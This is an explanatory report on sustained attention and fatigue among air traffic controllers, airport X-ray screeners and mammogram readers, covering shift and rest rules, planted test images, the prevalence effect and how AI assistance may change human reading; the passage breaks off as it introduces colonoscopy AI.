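The FAA panel supported limiting time on position because sustained attention falls with time on task, and it cited Mackworth's 1948 experiments. Mackworth's longest watch lasted two hours, but his participants were already missing many more signals after the first half-hour. If controllers resembled them, a two-hour limit would be far too long. Controllers probably sustain attention better because they talk, plan and give instructions, but that does not show that two hours is the right limit. The panel recommended that the FAA find out whether a shorter or longer limit would be better, and whether one limit suits every kind of facility and time of day. It suggested a dedicated study, or possibly an analysis of data that facilities already hold.

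Controllers can run out of mental capacity in heavy traffic, and the panel noted that even experienced controllers can miss up to 10% of potential conflicts. In light traffic, they can become bored or complacent, and underlying sleepiness can show. The panel cited a 2021 study in which supervising a self-driving vehicle exposed sleepiness that driving by hand had masked. Raw error counts could hide this problem because most aircraft fly by day, so most errors would probably happen then even if each night flight were at greater risk.

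The minutes after a handover are also risky because the incoming controller has only just begun to form the mental picture controllers work from, of where each aircraft is and where it is going. The briefing helps, but people forget to mention things, especially things they have stopped noticing. At the time of the panel's report, the FAA did not let controllers on midnight shifts combine all their work under one person for the first 90 minutes, or until 1:30 a.m. if that was later. The panel thought the purpose was to let both controllers learn the situation before one took a break, though it found no clear rationale for 90 minutes.

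Each extra handover therefore has a cost, which a manager has to weigh against the benefit of a fresh controller. A simple model shows how. Suppose that a fresh controller makes errors at a rate of a per hour, that the rate rises by b for every hour on position, and that each handover adds h expected errors. If breaks restore people completely and every stint lasts T hours, then:

average errors per hour = a + h/T + bT/2

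Longer stints mean fewer handovers, so the second term shrinks, but controllers spend more time tired, so the third grows. The total is lowest when:

T = √(2h/b)

As an invented example, suppose the error rate doubles over two hours (b = 0.5a) and a handover is as risky as 15 minutes of work by a fresh controller (h = 0.25a). The best stint is then one hour, and stints of half an hour or two hours would each lead to about 8% more errors. Two hours would be best only if a handover were as risky as an hour of work by a fresh controller. A better briefing lowers h, which shortens the best stint.

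These numbers are not suitable for setting rosters, but the FAA could estimate the real ones by dividing the errors made at each minute of a stint by the number of controllers still on position at that minute. Every stint includes the first ten minutes but few last nearly two hours, so a plain count would make early errors look more common than they are.

### How many people one post needs

Shorter stints also need more people if breaks stay the same length. One post that is staffed all week needs 168 hours of cover. A controller who works two hours on and 30 minutes off spends 80% of the time at the position. If she has a 40-hour contract and loses 15% of it to leave and training, she supplies:

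40 × 0.85 × 0.8 = 27.2 hours

The post therefore needs 168 / 27.2, or about 6.2 people. The table shows how other patterns change this number. IFATCA (2024), the international federation of controllers' associations, wants duty and breaks limited to a total of 32 hours a week. The last row uses that limit and assumes the same 15% loss.

| Pattern | Hours each person supplies | People per post |
|---|---|---|
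| Two hours on, 30 minutes off | 27.2 | 6.2 |
| 90 minutes on, 30 minutes off | 25.5 | 6.6 |
| One hour on, 30 minutes off | 22.7 | 7.4 |
| 30 minutes on, 30 minutes off | 17.0 | 9.9 |
| Two hours on, 30 minutes off, 32-hour week | 21.8 | 7.7 |

Moving controllers from two-hour to one-hour stints would require about a fifth more staff. Moving from two-hour stints to Mackworth's pattern of half an hour on and half an hour off would require 60% more, which helps to explain why no control centre uses it.

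Small facilities need more people than these figures suggest. Five controllers can cover four posts by taking turns to rest, but a single post needs a second controller for relief. Keeping two people on duty at all times takes 336 hours a week, or 9.9 people working 34 hours each.

If only five people staff a position, each must spend 33.6 hours a week at it. They are at work for 34 hours, which leaves almost no time for breaks. To keep their breaks, they would have to work 42 hours, an extra eight-hour shift every week. Managers who are short of staff must therefore take time from breaks or days off, unless they combine positions or reduce traffic.

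The FAA panel examined the work records of 10,363 controllers for the first ten weeks of 2024. About 26% of them averaged between 40 and 60 hours a week. Of all the runs of consecutive working days, 18% lasted six days, and one controller worked all 70 days. The panel concluded that the FAA had too few controllers by either of the agency's two methods of calculating how many it needed.

### The "rattler" and the panel's findings

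Short-staffed rosters also cut into controllers' sleep. The FAA's problems with this became public in March 2011, when two airliners landed at Washington's Reagan National Airport without help from the tower because the only controller on duty had fallen asleep. Other cases of controllers asleep at work followed. The FAA stopped putting one controller alone on most night shifts and required nine hours off before a day shift. The minimum before other shifts was eight hours, according to an earlier FAA order.

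It did not ban the roster that many experts considered the main cause. The 2-2-1, which controllers call the rattler, has two evening shifts, two day shifts and one midnight shift, each starting less than 24 hours after the start of the one before. Under the old rules a week could look like this:

| Day | Shift |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 p.m. to 11 p.m. |
| 2 | 2 p.m. to 10 p.m. |
| 3 | 7 a.m. to 3 p.m. |
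| 4 | 6 a.m. to 2 p.m., then 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. |

On this roster, a controller works five shifts in less than four full days and then has about 80 hours off. But she gets up before dawn on the day of the midnight shift and has to sleep that afternoon. In a 1995 study, controllers from the Miami centre kept sleep logs and recorded about eight hours of sleep before evening shifts, five before early morning shifts and 2.4 before the midnight shift. A 2012 NASA study found an average of 3.25 hours before the midnight shift. In 2014 a National Research Council committee was astonished that the FAA still allowed the roster, according to Wings Magazine's *FAA air traffic controllers still at risk* (2014).

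The 2-2-1 roster limits most people to one night a week, its long weekend is said to be popular, and some of the FAA's own studies found that people performed no worse on it than on the alternatives. The FAA panel answered the two main arguments for the roster, popularity and performance. In the FAA's 2001 survey of more than 4,000 controllers, those on the roster complained most often about the quick turnarounds, and many controllers preferred to stay on the same shift for weeks or months. The performance studies had compared the 2-2-1 with other tiring rosters, such as five midnight shifts in a row, so similar results were weak evidence in its favor. The panel's case is stronger on performance than on popularity, since the survey was more than 20 years old and the panel itself wanted a new one.

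Evidence that the roster causes errors is less direct. In the NASA study, 18% of controllers said they had been involved in an operational event, such as letting aircraft get too close, in the previous year, and 56% of those said fatigue had contributed. Insurance Journal's *Study on Air Traffic Controllers’ Chronic Fatigue Kept Secret* (2015) reports that the FAA declined to release the study for years and that the Associated Press obtained a draft. Because these explanations come from the controllers themselves, they can't show how many of the same mistakes a rested controller would have made. They are consistent, however, with what controllers reported about their alertness. In the past year, 61% had caught themselves about to doze off at work, including 70% of those who regularly worked midnight shifts.

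The panel found that about 69% of midnight shifts in January 2024 still began on the same day the controller had finished a day shift. It also found breaches of the existing rules. In the ten-week records, 562 morning shifts followed fewer than nine hours off, 148 same-day midnight shifts followed fewer than eight, and one controller seemed to have had only 50 minutes between two eight-hour shifts. The panel warned that these records needed checking and that some of the work may not have involved controlling aircraft.

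About 99.6% of the same-day midnight shifts complied with the eight-hour minimum, but controllers had slept for about three hours before these shifts. Perfect compliance would have left most controllers just as tired. The panel therefore asked the FAA to eliminate the 2-2-1 schedule and to require about 10 to 12 hours off before every shift, possibly more before midnight shifts.

### Rest rules since 2024

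In April 2024 the FAA's administrator ordered longer rests within 90 days. In May Arel (2024), the head of the FAA's air traffic organisation, told staff in *Controller Rest Periods* that the change would wait for talks with the union, which had not agreed to it, and reminded them of the existing limits. The agreement reached in July (NATCA, 2024) gave controllers 10 hours off between shifts and 12 hours off before and after a midnight shift. According to the FAA, it also limited consecutive overtime assignments. The new rest periods took effect in January 2025 through the FAA's *Basic Watch Schedules*.

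The requirement for 12 hours off before a midnight shift lasted one year. In August 2025 the FAA suspended it for all of 2026 in a notice, *Basic Watch Schedules* (2025), so the general minimum of 10 hours applies instead. The union agreed to the change. FAA officials said it would make staffing easier and that 10 hours matched industry standards, according to FLYING's *FAA Modifies Rest Rules for Air Traffic Controllers*.

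Whether the rattler is practical depends largely on those two hours. The FAA's standing order allows a day shift before an eight-hour midnight shift if the day shift starts no earlier than 5:30 a.m. A controller who works from 5:30 a.m. to 1:30 p.m. and then has 10 hours off can start again at 11:30 p.m., in time for a normal midnight shift. With 12 hours off, she could not start until 1:30 a.m., and someone else would have to cover the gap. The panel wanted extra rest before midnight shifts because people sleep badly in the daytime, but in 2026 controllers are guaranteed more rest after a midnight shift than before it.

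These controllers are still better off than they were before 2025, when the minimum rest between shifts was eight hours. It is unclear how much more they sleep in the extra two hours, particularly in the afternoon, when sleep is difficult. The panel counted breaches before the new rules took effect, so its figures can't show whether managers now follow them. Officials gave staffing as a reason for the change, so shortages evidently still mattered in 2025. The National Academies' *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Imperative* (2025) examined controllers' overtime for signs of understaffing. Unless facilities have more people or less traffic, longer rests between shifts leave managers with fewer ways to fill a roster.

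### Naps on midnight shifts

Controllers who arrive short of sleep can recover some of it by napping during the shift. The FAA's order forbade supervisors to let anyone sleep "during any period duties are assigned". The union contract defines a break as time when no duties are assigned, so napping during a break was arguably always allowed. But the FAA panel thought the wording might discourage controllers from napping. Even so, in a 2000 survey of 210 controllers, just over half said they had napped at work in the past year.

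The FAA's *Relief Periods* (2026), a notice that took effect on 6 August 2026, narrowed the ban to operational areas, where people control aircraft. Controllers may now nap elsewhere during their breaks if staffing and workload permit. The FAA and the union had agreed in 2024 to develop a policy with a minimum length for these breaks, but the amended paragraphs do not include a minimum. The notice expires on 24 December 2026.

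A minimum break would be hard to guarantee with two people on duty. In 2010 an FAA working group recommended breaks of two and a half hours on midnight shifts. On a shift from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m., if both controllers work until 1:30 a.m., each can then take one, with half an hour to spare. These breaks are meant to reduce sleep-related fatigue, but they can lengthen time on task, because while one controller sleeps, the other works alone for two and a half hours. That is longer than the two-hour limit and falls at the worst time of night. The contract allows for this, since it provides that managers may have to restrict breaks and rotation on midnight shifts.

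The sleeping controller is also the only relief, so a supervisor can recall her if traffic builds up, and she may have to take over a position while still groggy. The FAA plans to teach controllers how to become fully alert before they return to duty, and the panel wanted breaks long enough to allow for this.

When an aircraft is passed to a controller working alone between midnight and 5 a.m., the FAA requires that controller to accept it by telephone or with a keystroke. If there is no response, the sender must find out at once what has happened. This tests whether the lone controller is awake without adding artificial work, but only when aircraft arrive. Facilities may suspend the check when traffic increases, and the panel objected that this removes a safeguard when controllers are most tired.

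If one of two controllers calls in sick, the other may get no break and cannot easily declare herself too tired to work. The panel suggested extending someone's earlier shift, keeping a controller in reserve, or temporarily closing some airspace so she could rest. The FAA is short of staff for the first two options, and the third delays flights.

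## Airport X-ray screeners: rotation and planted test images

European airport screeners normally look at X-ray images for no more than 20 minutes at a time, while American controllers may spend two hours at a position. Many airports also plant test images among the real ones, and researchers have used screeners' results on these images to check whether 20 minutes is the right limit.

### The screener's task

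Screeners look at an X-ray image of each bag and decide whether a colleague should search it. They look for guns, knives, improvised bombs and other items such as self-defence sprays, according to CASRA's *Science & Security* (2020), a newsletter from a Swiss organisation that studies airport security. At one international airport, screeners had up to 20 seconds per bag but took fewer than four on average, and they sent 11% to 12% of bags for a manual search. Screeners find forbidden liquids fairly often but rarely see a real gun or bomb.

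A screener has to give an answer for every image, unlike the operator in the chemical plant. If she stops working, the queue stops too, so she is probably more likely to miss a threat by looking too briefly than by not looking at all.

Newer machines take three-dimensional scans, which screeners can rotate and slice, and detect explosives automatically. The screener then has to decide how far to trust the alarm. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021) cites several studies in which people complied with alarms more often when the alarms had a higher positive predictive value (PPV), which is the probability that a target is present when the machine gives an alarm. If p is the prevalence, H the machine's hit rate and F its false-alarm rate, then:

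PPV = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

Suppose, using invented figures, that one bag in a million contains explosives, and that the machine gives an alarm for 90% of those bags and 5% of harmless ones. Only about one alarm in 56,000 is then real. A screener who checks every alarm carefully will almost never find explosives, so she may well become less careful.

### Where the 20-minute limit came from

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), cabin baggage screeners should "normally not spend more than 20 minutes continuously reviewing images" and must then stop reviewing images for at least 10 minutes. The limit applies only while images arrive without interruption, so a screener at a quiet checkpoint may review images for longer. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (2026) amended other parts of these rules but did not change the limit.

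Screeners don't have to rest during the 10 minutes. They usually work in teams and rotate to other posts, where they help passengers unpack, check people at the metal detector or search bags by hand. A screen in constant use needs one and a half people under this rule, but the airport has to staff the other posts anyway, so rotation costs it much less than relief costs a control centre. Rotation may also work better than the switch between two watching tasks that barely helped Helton and Russell's students, because searching a bag by hand differs greatly from watching a screen.

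This arrangement is less convenient for airports that have moved screeners to quiet rooms away from the checkpoint. Their screeners lose time walking back and forth, so these airports would like longer spells.

In 2015, American screeners worked at the X-ray screen for 30 minutes at a time, with about an hour away from it between turns. *Determining the Optimal Time on X-ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers* (Speed, Silva and colleagues, 2015) describes a plan to test what happens when screeners review images for two hours, and whether some people last longer than others.

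European regulators seem to have taken their number from laboratory vigilance studies, in which performance often declines after 15 to 20 minutes, rather than from research on baggage. Buser (2023) suggests this in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Basel. Her evidence is a 2019 personal communication from an airport security expert, so the history is uncertain.

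### Detection during longer spells

In a laboratory experiment that Buser describes, 71 professional screeners inspected bags for an hour. One group took a 10-minute break after every 20 minutes, as in the European rule, and the other worked straight through. Everyone did the test twice, once with threats in 12.5% of the bags and once with threats in 50%. Neither group became worse at telling dangerous bags from harmless ones, and this ability rose slightly after the first 20 minutes. Breaks made no difference to performance, although people who worked without them reported more distress.

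Threats were much more common in this experiment than at an airport, and missing one harmed nobody. The researchers therefore ran a field trial. The national aviation authorities allowed it on condition that the researchers monitored detection and stopped at once if security suffered. In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned screeners at an international airport to two groups for 18 weeks. The 22 people in one group could look at images for up to 60 minutes, or stop earlier if they felt tired. The 19 in the other kept to about 20 minutes. Both groups worked in a remote room, and the researchers scored them on planted test images.

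| | Up to 60 minutes | About 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Average session | 34.7 minutes | 20.8 minutes |
| Test images detected | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| Bags sent for manual search | 11.3% | 12.0% |
| Average time per bag | 3.6 seconds | 3.8 seconds |

None of the differences in performance was statistically significant, but the groups were so small that the true difference in detection could be as large as four percentage points in either direction. Sessions in the first group averaged 35 minutes, so the trial provides much weaker evidence about the last part of the hour.

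Within the longer sessions, detection fell over time when screeners had many images to inspect per minute, but there was no clear decline when they had fewer. The table below shows hit rates for a typical screener around midday, calculated from the published odds ratios. "Early" and "late" mean one standard deviation below and above the average time into a session, and "light" and "heavy" mean the same for workload.

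| Workload | Early in the session | Late in the session |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 87% | 88% |
| Average | 87% | 85% |
| Heavy | 87% | 81% |

Buser and colleagues describe detection under an average workload as stable because the fall of about two points was not statistically significant. But with only 6,332 test images, they could easily have missed a small decline. The rise in misses under a heavy workload, from about 13% to 19%, matters more, though only 15% of images appeared under such a workload.

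Tired screeners could end a session early, so those still working late in a session may have been the ones who felt fresh. This probably didn't distort the results much, because screeners reported choosing to end only 129 of the 1,170 longer sessions early.

A much larger set of records shows that detection does decline slightly within the 20-minute limit. Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments*, analysed 642,035 test images seen by 1,482 screeners at a European airport over two years, in sessions of 5 to 25 minutes. Their odds ratios imply that a typical screener's hit rate fell from about 87.2% early in a session to 86.6% late in it. The fall was steeper for busier screeners, but the researchers may have underestimated this effect because they had only each person's average workload for the day, which blurs the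 difference between busy and quiet spells.

Differences between screeners were much larger than the decline over a session. On the same model, a screener one standard deviation better than average would catch about 92% of test images, and one equally far below average would catch about 80%. Airports would therefore probably catch more threats by selecting and training screeners well than by shortening their sessions. Moving screeners to a quiet, remote room also seems to help. They caught 1.14 percentage points more test images there than at the checkpoint, roughly twice what they lost over a session. Latscha and colleagues can't tell whether the quiet caused this or whether screeners reject bags more readily when they can't see the queue.

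The best evidence for a limit near 20 minutes comes from a 2016 study by Meuter and Lacherez, who used planted images at another airport in sessions of up to 30 minutes. As Buser and colleagues report it, detection held steady when screeners inspected few images per minute. Above 5.4 images per minute, it fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30. If that is right, misses more than doubled, and most of the increase came after the European limit. But Buser's thesis gives the fall as only two percentage points, which matches the 20-minute figure, not the 30-minute one. What counts as a high workload also varies between airports. Screeners in the longer sessions of the 2023 trial inspected about seven images per minute on average, which Meuter and Lacherez would have counted as high.

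### Why screeners speed up

Screeners usually get faster when they work for a long time, whereas people in the classic laboratory decline get slower as well as less accurate. In the 2023 trial, screeners spent less time on each bag and sent fewer bags for a manual search as a session went on. In a 2007 laboratory study by Ghylin and colleagues, professional screeners worked four one-hour blocks. After the first hour, their hit rate, false-alarm rate and response times fell, but their sensitivity did not (measured with A′, the index that shifts in bias can distort). They also spent less of their time actively searching each image.

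These results don't fit the underload account, which predicts that screeners do worst when they have the fewest images. They only partly fit the depleted-resources account, which doesn't explain why tired people would speed up. The researchers prefer Rubinstein's 2020 theory that people save mental effort by searching more briefly, and so report fewer threats. Latscha and colleagues found some support for this theory. As a session went on, screeners gave up sooner on images where they missed a threat, but took about as long as before to find the threats they caught.

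If this theory is right, airports could also address the problem by limiting how fast images arrive or removing the pressure of a visible queue. A break might still help, but only if the screener returns willing to search for longer.

Buser and colleagues suggest that spells of 30 to 40 minutes would suit most screeners, if trials at other airports give similar results. On average, the screeners put the best length at about 32 minutes and said that work became difficult after about 39. The suggested range seems reasonable for a quiet room with a moderate workload, particularly if people may stop when they are tired, but requiring 40 minutes of everyone at a busy checkpoint would be riskier. Neither field study covered the middle of the night. The 2023 trial included sessions between 4 a.m. and 8 p.m., and Latscha's group left out those between 10 p.m. and 3 a.m. The evidence gives no reason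 to think that detection collapses at 20 minutes, and a time limit that varied with the number of images per minute would fit it better than a fixed one.

### The prevalence effect

In experiments published in 2005 and 2007, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. This is known as the prevalence effect.

Most of the effect seems to come from a change in criterion. In the laboratory experiment with 71 screeners, people reported a smaller share of the threats when 12.5% of bags contained one than when 50% did, but they also made fewer false alarms and decided faster. The usual measure of sensitivity, d′, was higher when threats were rare. Wolfe's group had found the same pattern, and they and Buser consider it implausible that people become quicker and better at detecting threats just because there are fewer of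 them.

The error lies in how d′ works. It assumes that the bell curves for harmless and dangerous bags have equal width. Some threats are obvious and others barely visible, so the curve for dangerous bags is probably wider. A measure called dₐ allows for this:

dₐ = √[2 / (1 + s²)] × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

Here, s is the width of the harmless curve divided by the width of the dangerous one. Buser estimated it at 0.65, close to earlier estimates of about 0.6. The invented example below uses 0.65 to show what happens when a screener becomes stricter about what she reports but sees just as well as before.

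| | Threats common | Threats rare |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate F | 20% | 3% |
| Hit rate H | 90% | 73% |
| Threats missed | 10% | 27% |
| d′ | 2.12 | 2.49 |
| dₐ | 2.17 | 2.17 |

The screener misses nearly three times as many threats, yet a manager who relied on d′ would conclude that she had improved.

Telling people how common threats are doesn't seem to help much. Buser told the screeners the rate before each test, but they still took time to adjust. Over the first 20 minutes they became more willing to report threats if threats were common and less willing if they were rare, and then they stayed about the same. People apparently have to experience the rate themselves, which fits the idea that part of the decline during a watch is a change in what they expect.

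### How threat image projection works

Since real threats are rare, many airports add false ones through threat image projection, or TIP. The system picks a bag at random and adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the bag's own image. The screener doesn't know this has happened. If she suspects a threat, she presses a button or marks the place on the screen. The system records whether she detected the item and how long she took, then immediately shows a message that it was a test. She also gets a message if she missed it. In the 2023 trial, the airport then screened the bag again without the false item, in case it contained a real threat.

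Airports usually plant test images in 1% to 4% of bags. In the longer sessions of the 2023 trial, screeners saw about one test image every six and a half minutes.

TIP gives screeners the feedback that control-room operators lack. Bainbridge's and Gawron's objections to false signals mostly don't apply to it, because the system reveals each test immediately and delays passengers by only a few seconds.

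Airports and authorities typically calculate each screener's hit rate over six months, and a low score can lead to extra training. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920* (2025) has required anyone who operates X-ray equipment to pass a separate, standardised image interpretation test since January 2026, both for initial certification and for renewal. Renewal also requires either a practical test or an evaluation of job performance. TIP scores would be useful in such an evaluation, although the amendment doesn't mention them. A screener who fails to renew certification within a reasonable time, normally three months at most, loses authorisation.

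### What TIP scores can and can't show

A score that affects someone's job should be reliable, meaning that a second set of similar tests would rank people in much the same order. Reliability runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for perfect agreement. Buser examined four years of records from one airport, with about 1.2 million test images and 728 screeners. She recommends a reliability of at least 0.7 for a first indication of who is doing well, and at least 0.8 if the score has consequences such as compulsory training.

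She found that reliability, r, rose with the number of test images as a standard statistical formula predicts, with r / (1 − r) proportional to the number of images. In the first half-year, 92 images were enough for a reliability of 0.7. By the formula, about 158 would give 0.8, while 20 would give only 0.34. Latscha and colleagues report that airports usually analyse the scores of anyone who has seen at least 20 test images in six months. A manager who used scores based on so few images to decide who needed retraining would be choosing people largely by chance.

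The scores became less reliable over the years. By the last half-year, a screener had to see 205 images for a reliability of 0.7, and therefore about 351 for 0.8, which is slightly more than the average screener saw in six months. Hit rates had risen, which left less room for differences between people. Screeners may have improved, but Buser suspects they had become familiar with the images. She recommends replacing some images regularly, for example 10% every year.

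About a third of test images look unrealistic, according to a 2022 study by Riz à Porta and colleagues. A screener may therefore learn to spot the signs of a pasted image, and could then score well without being good at finding bombs.

To check whether this made the scores meaningless, Buser compared them with results from 1,194 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real weapons or other forbidden items through the checkpoint. Screeners with higher TIP scores also did better in the covert tests, so the scores measure something useful. But screeners caught only 79.5% of the covert items, a lower rate than for the planted images, so an airport that relied on TIP scores alone would overestimate how many real threats it catches. Covert tests are more realistic, but each screener had taken only two or three in four years, far too few to judge an individual.

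A screener can also raise her TIP score by rejecting more bags. In the example above, she would go from 73% to 90% by returning to her less strict criterion, without getting any better at telling threats from harmless items. Most systems can't detect this directly because they record how many bags she rejects but not how many of those were harmless. A newer version of TIP shows an image of an entire prepared bag instead of adding a threat to a passenger's bag. This lets the airport include bags it knows are harmless and measure false alarms as well.

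Threat image projection (TIP) makes threats seem more common than they are, which is partly its purpose. Almost every gun or bomb a screener sees will be a test, but she has to respond before she finds out, so expecting a test gives her no reason to ignore what she sees. If she becomes readier to report threats than the real rate would justify, the main drawback is some unnecessary bag searches. A test rate of 1% to 4% may still be too low to make much difference. In the laboratory, screeners were less willing to report threats when the threat rate was 12.5% than when it was 50%.

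It is also unclear how much TIP improves the detection of real threats, because the screeners in both recent field studies worked with planted images throughout. An airport could find out by varying the rate of planted images between checkpoints and comparing how many items covert testers smuggle past each one.

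## Medical image readers: a breast-screening trial, and skill loss when AI assists

Like airport screeners, people who read mammograms (breast X-rays) search a long series of images for something rare. Screening programmes record each decision and later learn which women had cancer, so researchers can study how well readers detect real targets instead of planted ones. In England two people read every woman's mammograms, so researchers can also test how far one reader makes up for the other's lapses.

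### Reading a batch in opposite orders

In England, two readers each decide whether to recall a woman for further tests, and other readers settle any disagreement. Software groups the mammograms into batches, typically of about 35 women, and both readers normally go through a batch in the same order. If their attention declines during a batch, both will be least attentive for the same women. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested whether the readers would find more cancers if one of them went through the batch in reverse order.

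An invented example shows why this might help. Suppose each reader misses 10% of cancers in the first half of a batch and 30% in the second, and that their misses are independent. If they read in the same order, both miss 1% of cancers in the first half and 9% in the second, or 5% on average. If they read in opposite orders, every case gets one fresh reader and one tired one, so both miss 10% × 30%, or 3%, throughout.

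The trial ran for a year at each of 46 screening centres between 2012 and 2014, with 360 readers. When a reader opened a batch, the software randomly assigned it to one of four groups. In two groups, the batch's two readers worked in opposite orders. In the third, both worked forwards, and in the fourth, both worked backwards. The fourth group kept readers from guessing whether their orders matched, since a reader working backwards could be in either a same-order or an opposite-order group.

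| | Opposite orders | Same order |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 596,642 | 597,505 |
| Cancers detected | 0.88% | 0.87% |
| Women recalled | 4.14% | 4.17% |
| Readers disagreed | 3.43% | 3.48% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. At most centres the second reader could look up the first reader's decision, which might have hidden a benefit, but the result was the same at the 16 centres that prevented such lookups.

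Despite the trial's size, this comparison is a weak test of whether attention declines. About 11 women in 1,000 had a cancer that the readers found or that symptoms revealed within three years. In the invented example, reading in opposite orders catches an extra 2% of these cancers, or about two per 10,000 women. The trial's margin of error was from two fewer to four more per 10,000, so readers could have become three times as likely to miss a cancer without the comparison detecting it. A second reader catches most of what a tired colleague misses, whatever the order. Screening centres can reasonably conclude that reversing the order isn't worth the trouble, particularly as some readers also had to reverse their paperwork.

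Individual readers' decisions provide better evidence. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues compared the first reader's results at each position in the batch. The odds of detecting a cancer were almost the same at the 40th woman as at the first, with a margin of error from 7% lower to 5% higher. But the share of women the reader wanted to recall fell from 6.4% to 4.6%. Readers cleared more healthy women later in the batch, with no sign that they missed more cancers.

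### Longer sessions and the effect of breaks

A batch of 40 takes only 20 to 30 minutes, so readers might have finished before a decline set in. But many went straight on to further batches. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) reconstructed these longer sessions from the times of the trial's recorded decisions. They counted 20 minutes without a decision as a break and followed readers through the images of up to 200 women, which took most readers over two hours. The figures below come from a statistical model that allows for differences between the women.

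| Women read since the last break | Share the reader would recall | Average time per woman |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.66% | 73.7 seconds |
| 100 | 3.69% | 60.6 seconds |
| 200 | 3.24% | 55.1 seconds |

Readers' criterion rose, meaning they became stricter about recalling women, while their ability to tell cancers from healthy cases (d′) stayed about the same. English readers recall women on slight evidence, and only about one in five of those recalled has cancer, so when readers become a little stricter, most of the women they no longer recall are healthy. In a programme that screens two million women a year, the difference between the highest and lowest recall rates in the table would amount to 28,400 recalls a year.

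Taylor-Phillips and colleagues conclude that cancer detection did not change as readers worked through 200 women's mammograms, but their results are also consistent with a modest fall. They estimate that the odds of detecting a cancer are multiplied by 0.998 for every five extra women read. Over 200 women, that compounds to 0.998⁴⁰, or about 8% lower odds, with a margin of error from 21% lower to 3% higher.

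Across 100 women, the same estimate gives a fall of about 4%, close to the result from Norway. *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance* (Backmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) examined 2.9 million readings there. According to Taylor-Phillips and colleagues' summary, over each reader's first 100 cases, detected cancers fell by 0.2 per 1,000 women (5%) and false alarms fell by 10 per 1,000 (19%). The fall in detection was statistically significant in Norway but not in England, though the two falls may well be the same size.

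In the Norwegian data, as a reader works through 100 cases, she wrongly flags 50 fewer healthy women for each additional cancer she misses. Whether that is a good trade depends on how harmful a missed cancer is compared with a false alarm, as in the formula for the best threshold. The second reader will also catch some of the cancers the first reader misses. Radiologists may put difficult cases aside for later, which could explain part of the Norwegian pattern. The English software recorded when readers changed the order of cases, and these changes did not explain the English results.

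Breaks seem to reset readers' threshold for recalling women instead of restoring their ability to see cancers. After at least eight hours away, readers began by recalling about 5% of women, compared with 4.7% when shorter breaks were also included. The same research group had noticed the pattern earlier at a single centre. Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues (2012) reported in *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* that seven readers there recalled more women in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten.

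American radiologists changed even faster when reading three-dimensional mammograms (tomosynthesis). According to AuntMinnie's *Batch reading of DBT exams leads to reader performance boost*, their false-alarm rate fell from 15.5% on the first examination in a batch to 10.5% after three in a row, with no significant change in the share of cancers found. Three examinations are too few for fatigue to explain the change. The researchers suggest that the eye adapts to the images. If so, the start of a session is a warm-up period, and each extra break would add another.

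Time of day made little difference in the English trial. Readers found cancer in 0.85% of women, whether the batch was the first of the day for both its readers or a later one for both. These results don't measure the effect of night work.

### Why detection held up

Having a second reader helps to explain why reversing the order made no difference, but not why each reader's own detection stayed nearly level. That is probably partly because readers control the pace. A tumour stays on the screen, unlike a skip of Mackworth's pointer, so a reader who loses concentration can look again. The airport trial supports this explanation, since screeners' detection fell over a session mainly when images arrived quickly.

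Readers can also pause when they like. They are experts who must read at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year, and they know that a missed cancer could be fatal. These conditions occur together in English screening, so the data can't show which matters most. Earlier radar research began a dispute over whether laboratory findings apply to real work, and Taylor-Phillips and colleagues see their result as a warning against assuming that they do without checking. They add that the result probably extends only to other image-reading jobs in which people set their own pace.

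They recommend letting readers read mammograms from up to 200 women without a break if they wish. Readers who felt tired could stop, so the figures for the 200th woman come only from people who chose to continue. A manager who required everyone to read 200 might get worse results. A limit based on the number of women would also have to change with the technology, because tomosynthesis takes about twice as long to read as an ordinary mammogram, according to *Measuring reader fatigue in the interpretation of screening digital breast tomosynthesis (DBT)*.

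Centres might gain more from choosing the order of cases than from reversing it. Dutch researchers found that radiologists read mammograms slightly more accurately, and faster, when the cases were arranged in order of increasing breast density, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammogram reads improve when arranged from low to high breast density*. The researchers want larger studies before anyone relies on this finding.

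### When AI takes over some of the reading

AI could reduce the number of images people read, which could change what they expect to find. In *Possible strategies for use of AI in screen-reading of mammograms*, Larsen describes an analysis of 122,969 past examinations in which combinations of AI and radiologists halved the number of readings. The estimated detection rate was 0.59% to 0.60%, compared with 0.61% for two human readers, or one or two fewer cancers detected per 10,000 women.

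The effect on attention depends on which part of the reading the AI takes over. If it clears the mammograms that look most normal and people read the rest, about 1.2% of the cases they read have cancer, up from about 0.6%. The prevalence effect suggests that they would be somewhat more willing to recall women. If the AI instead replaces one of the two readers, the remaining reader sees cancer as rarely as before and no longer has a colleague to catch some of the cancers they miss. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covered 99,013 mammograms and found that the first reader's recalls led to 616 cancer diagnoses, and the second reader's extra recalls led to another 82.

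An analysis of old examinations can't show how readers behave when they know software has checked, or will check, the same image. A reader who relies on the software may search less carefully, and may continue to do so when it is off. The most discussed evidence on this second possibility comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to find and remove growths.

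### Polish endoscopists before and after AI

The growths that matter most are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. Hospitals judge endoscopists, the doctors who perform colonoscopies, partly by their adenoma detection rate. This is the percentage of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. AI software marks suspected growths on the video as the doctor watches.

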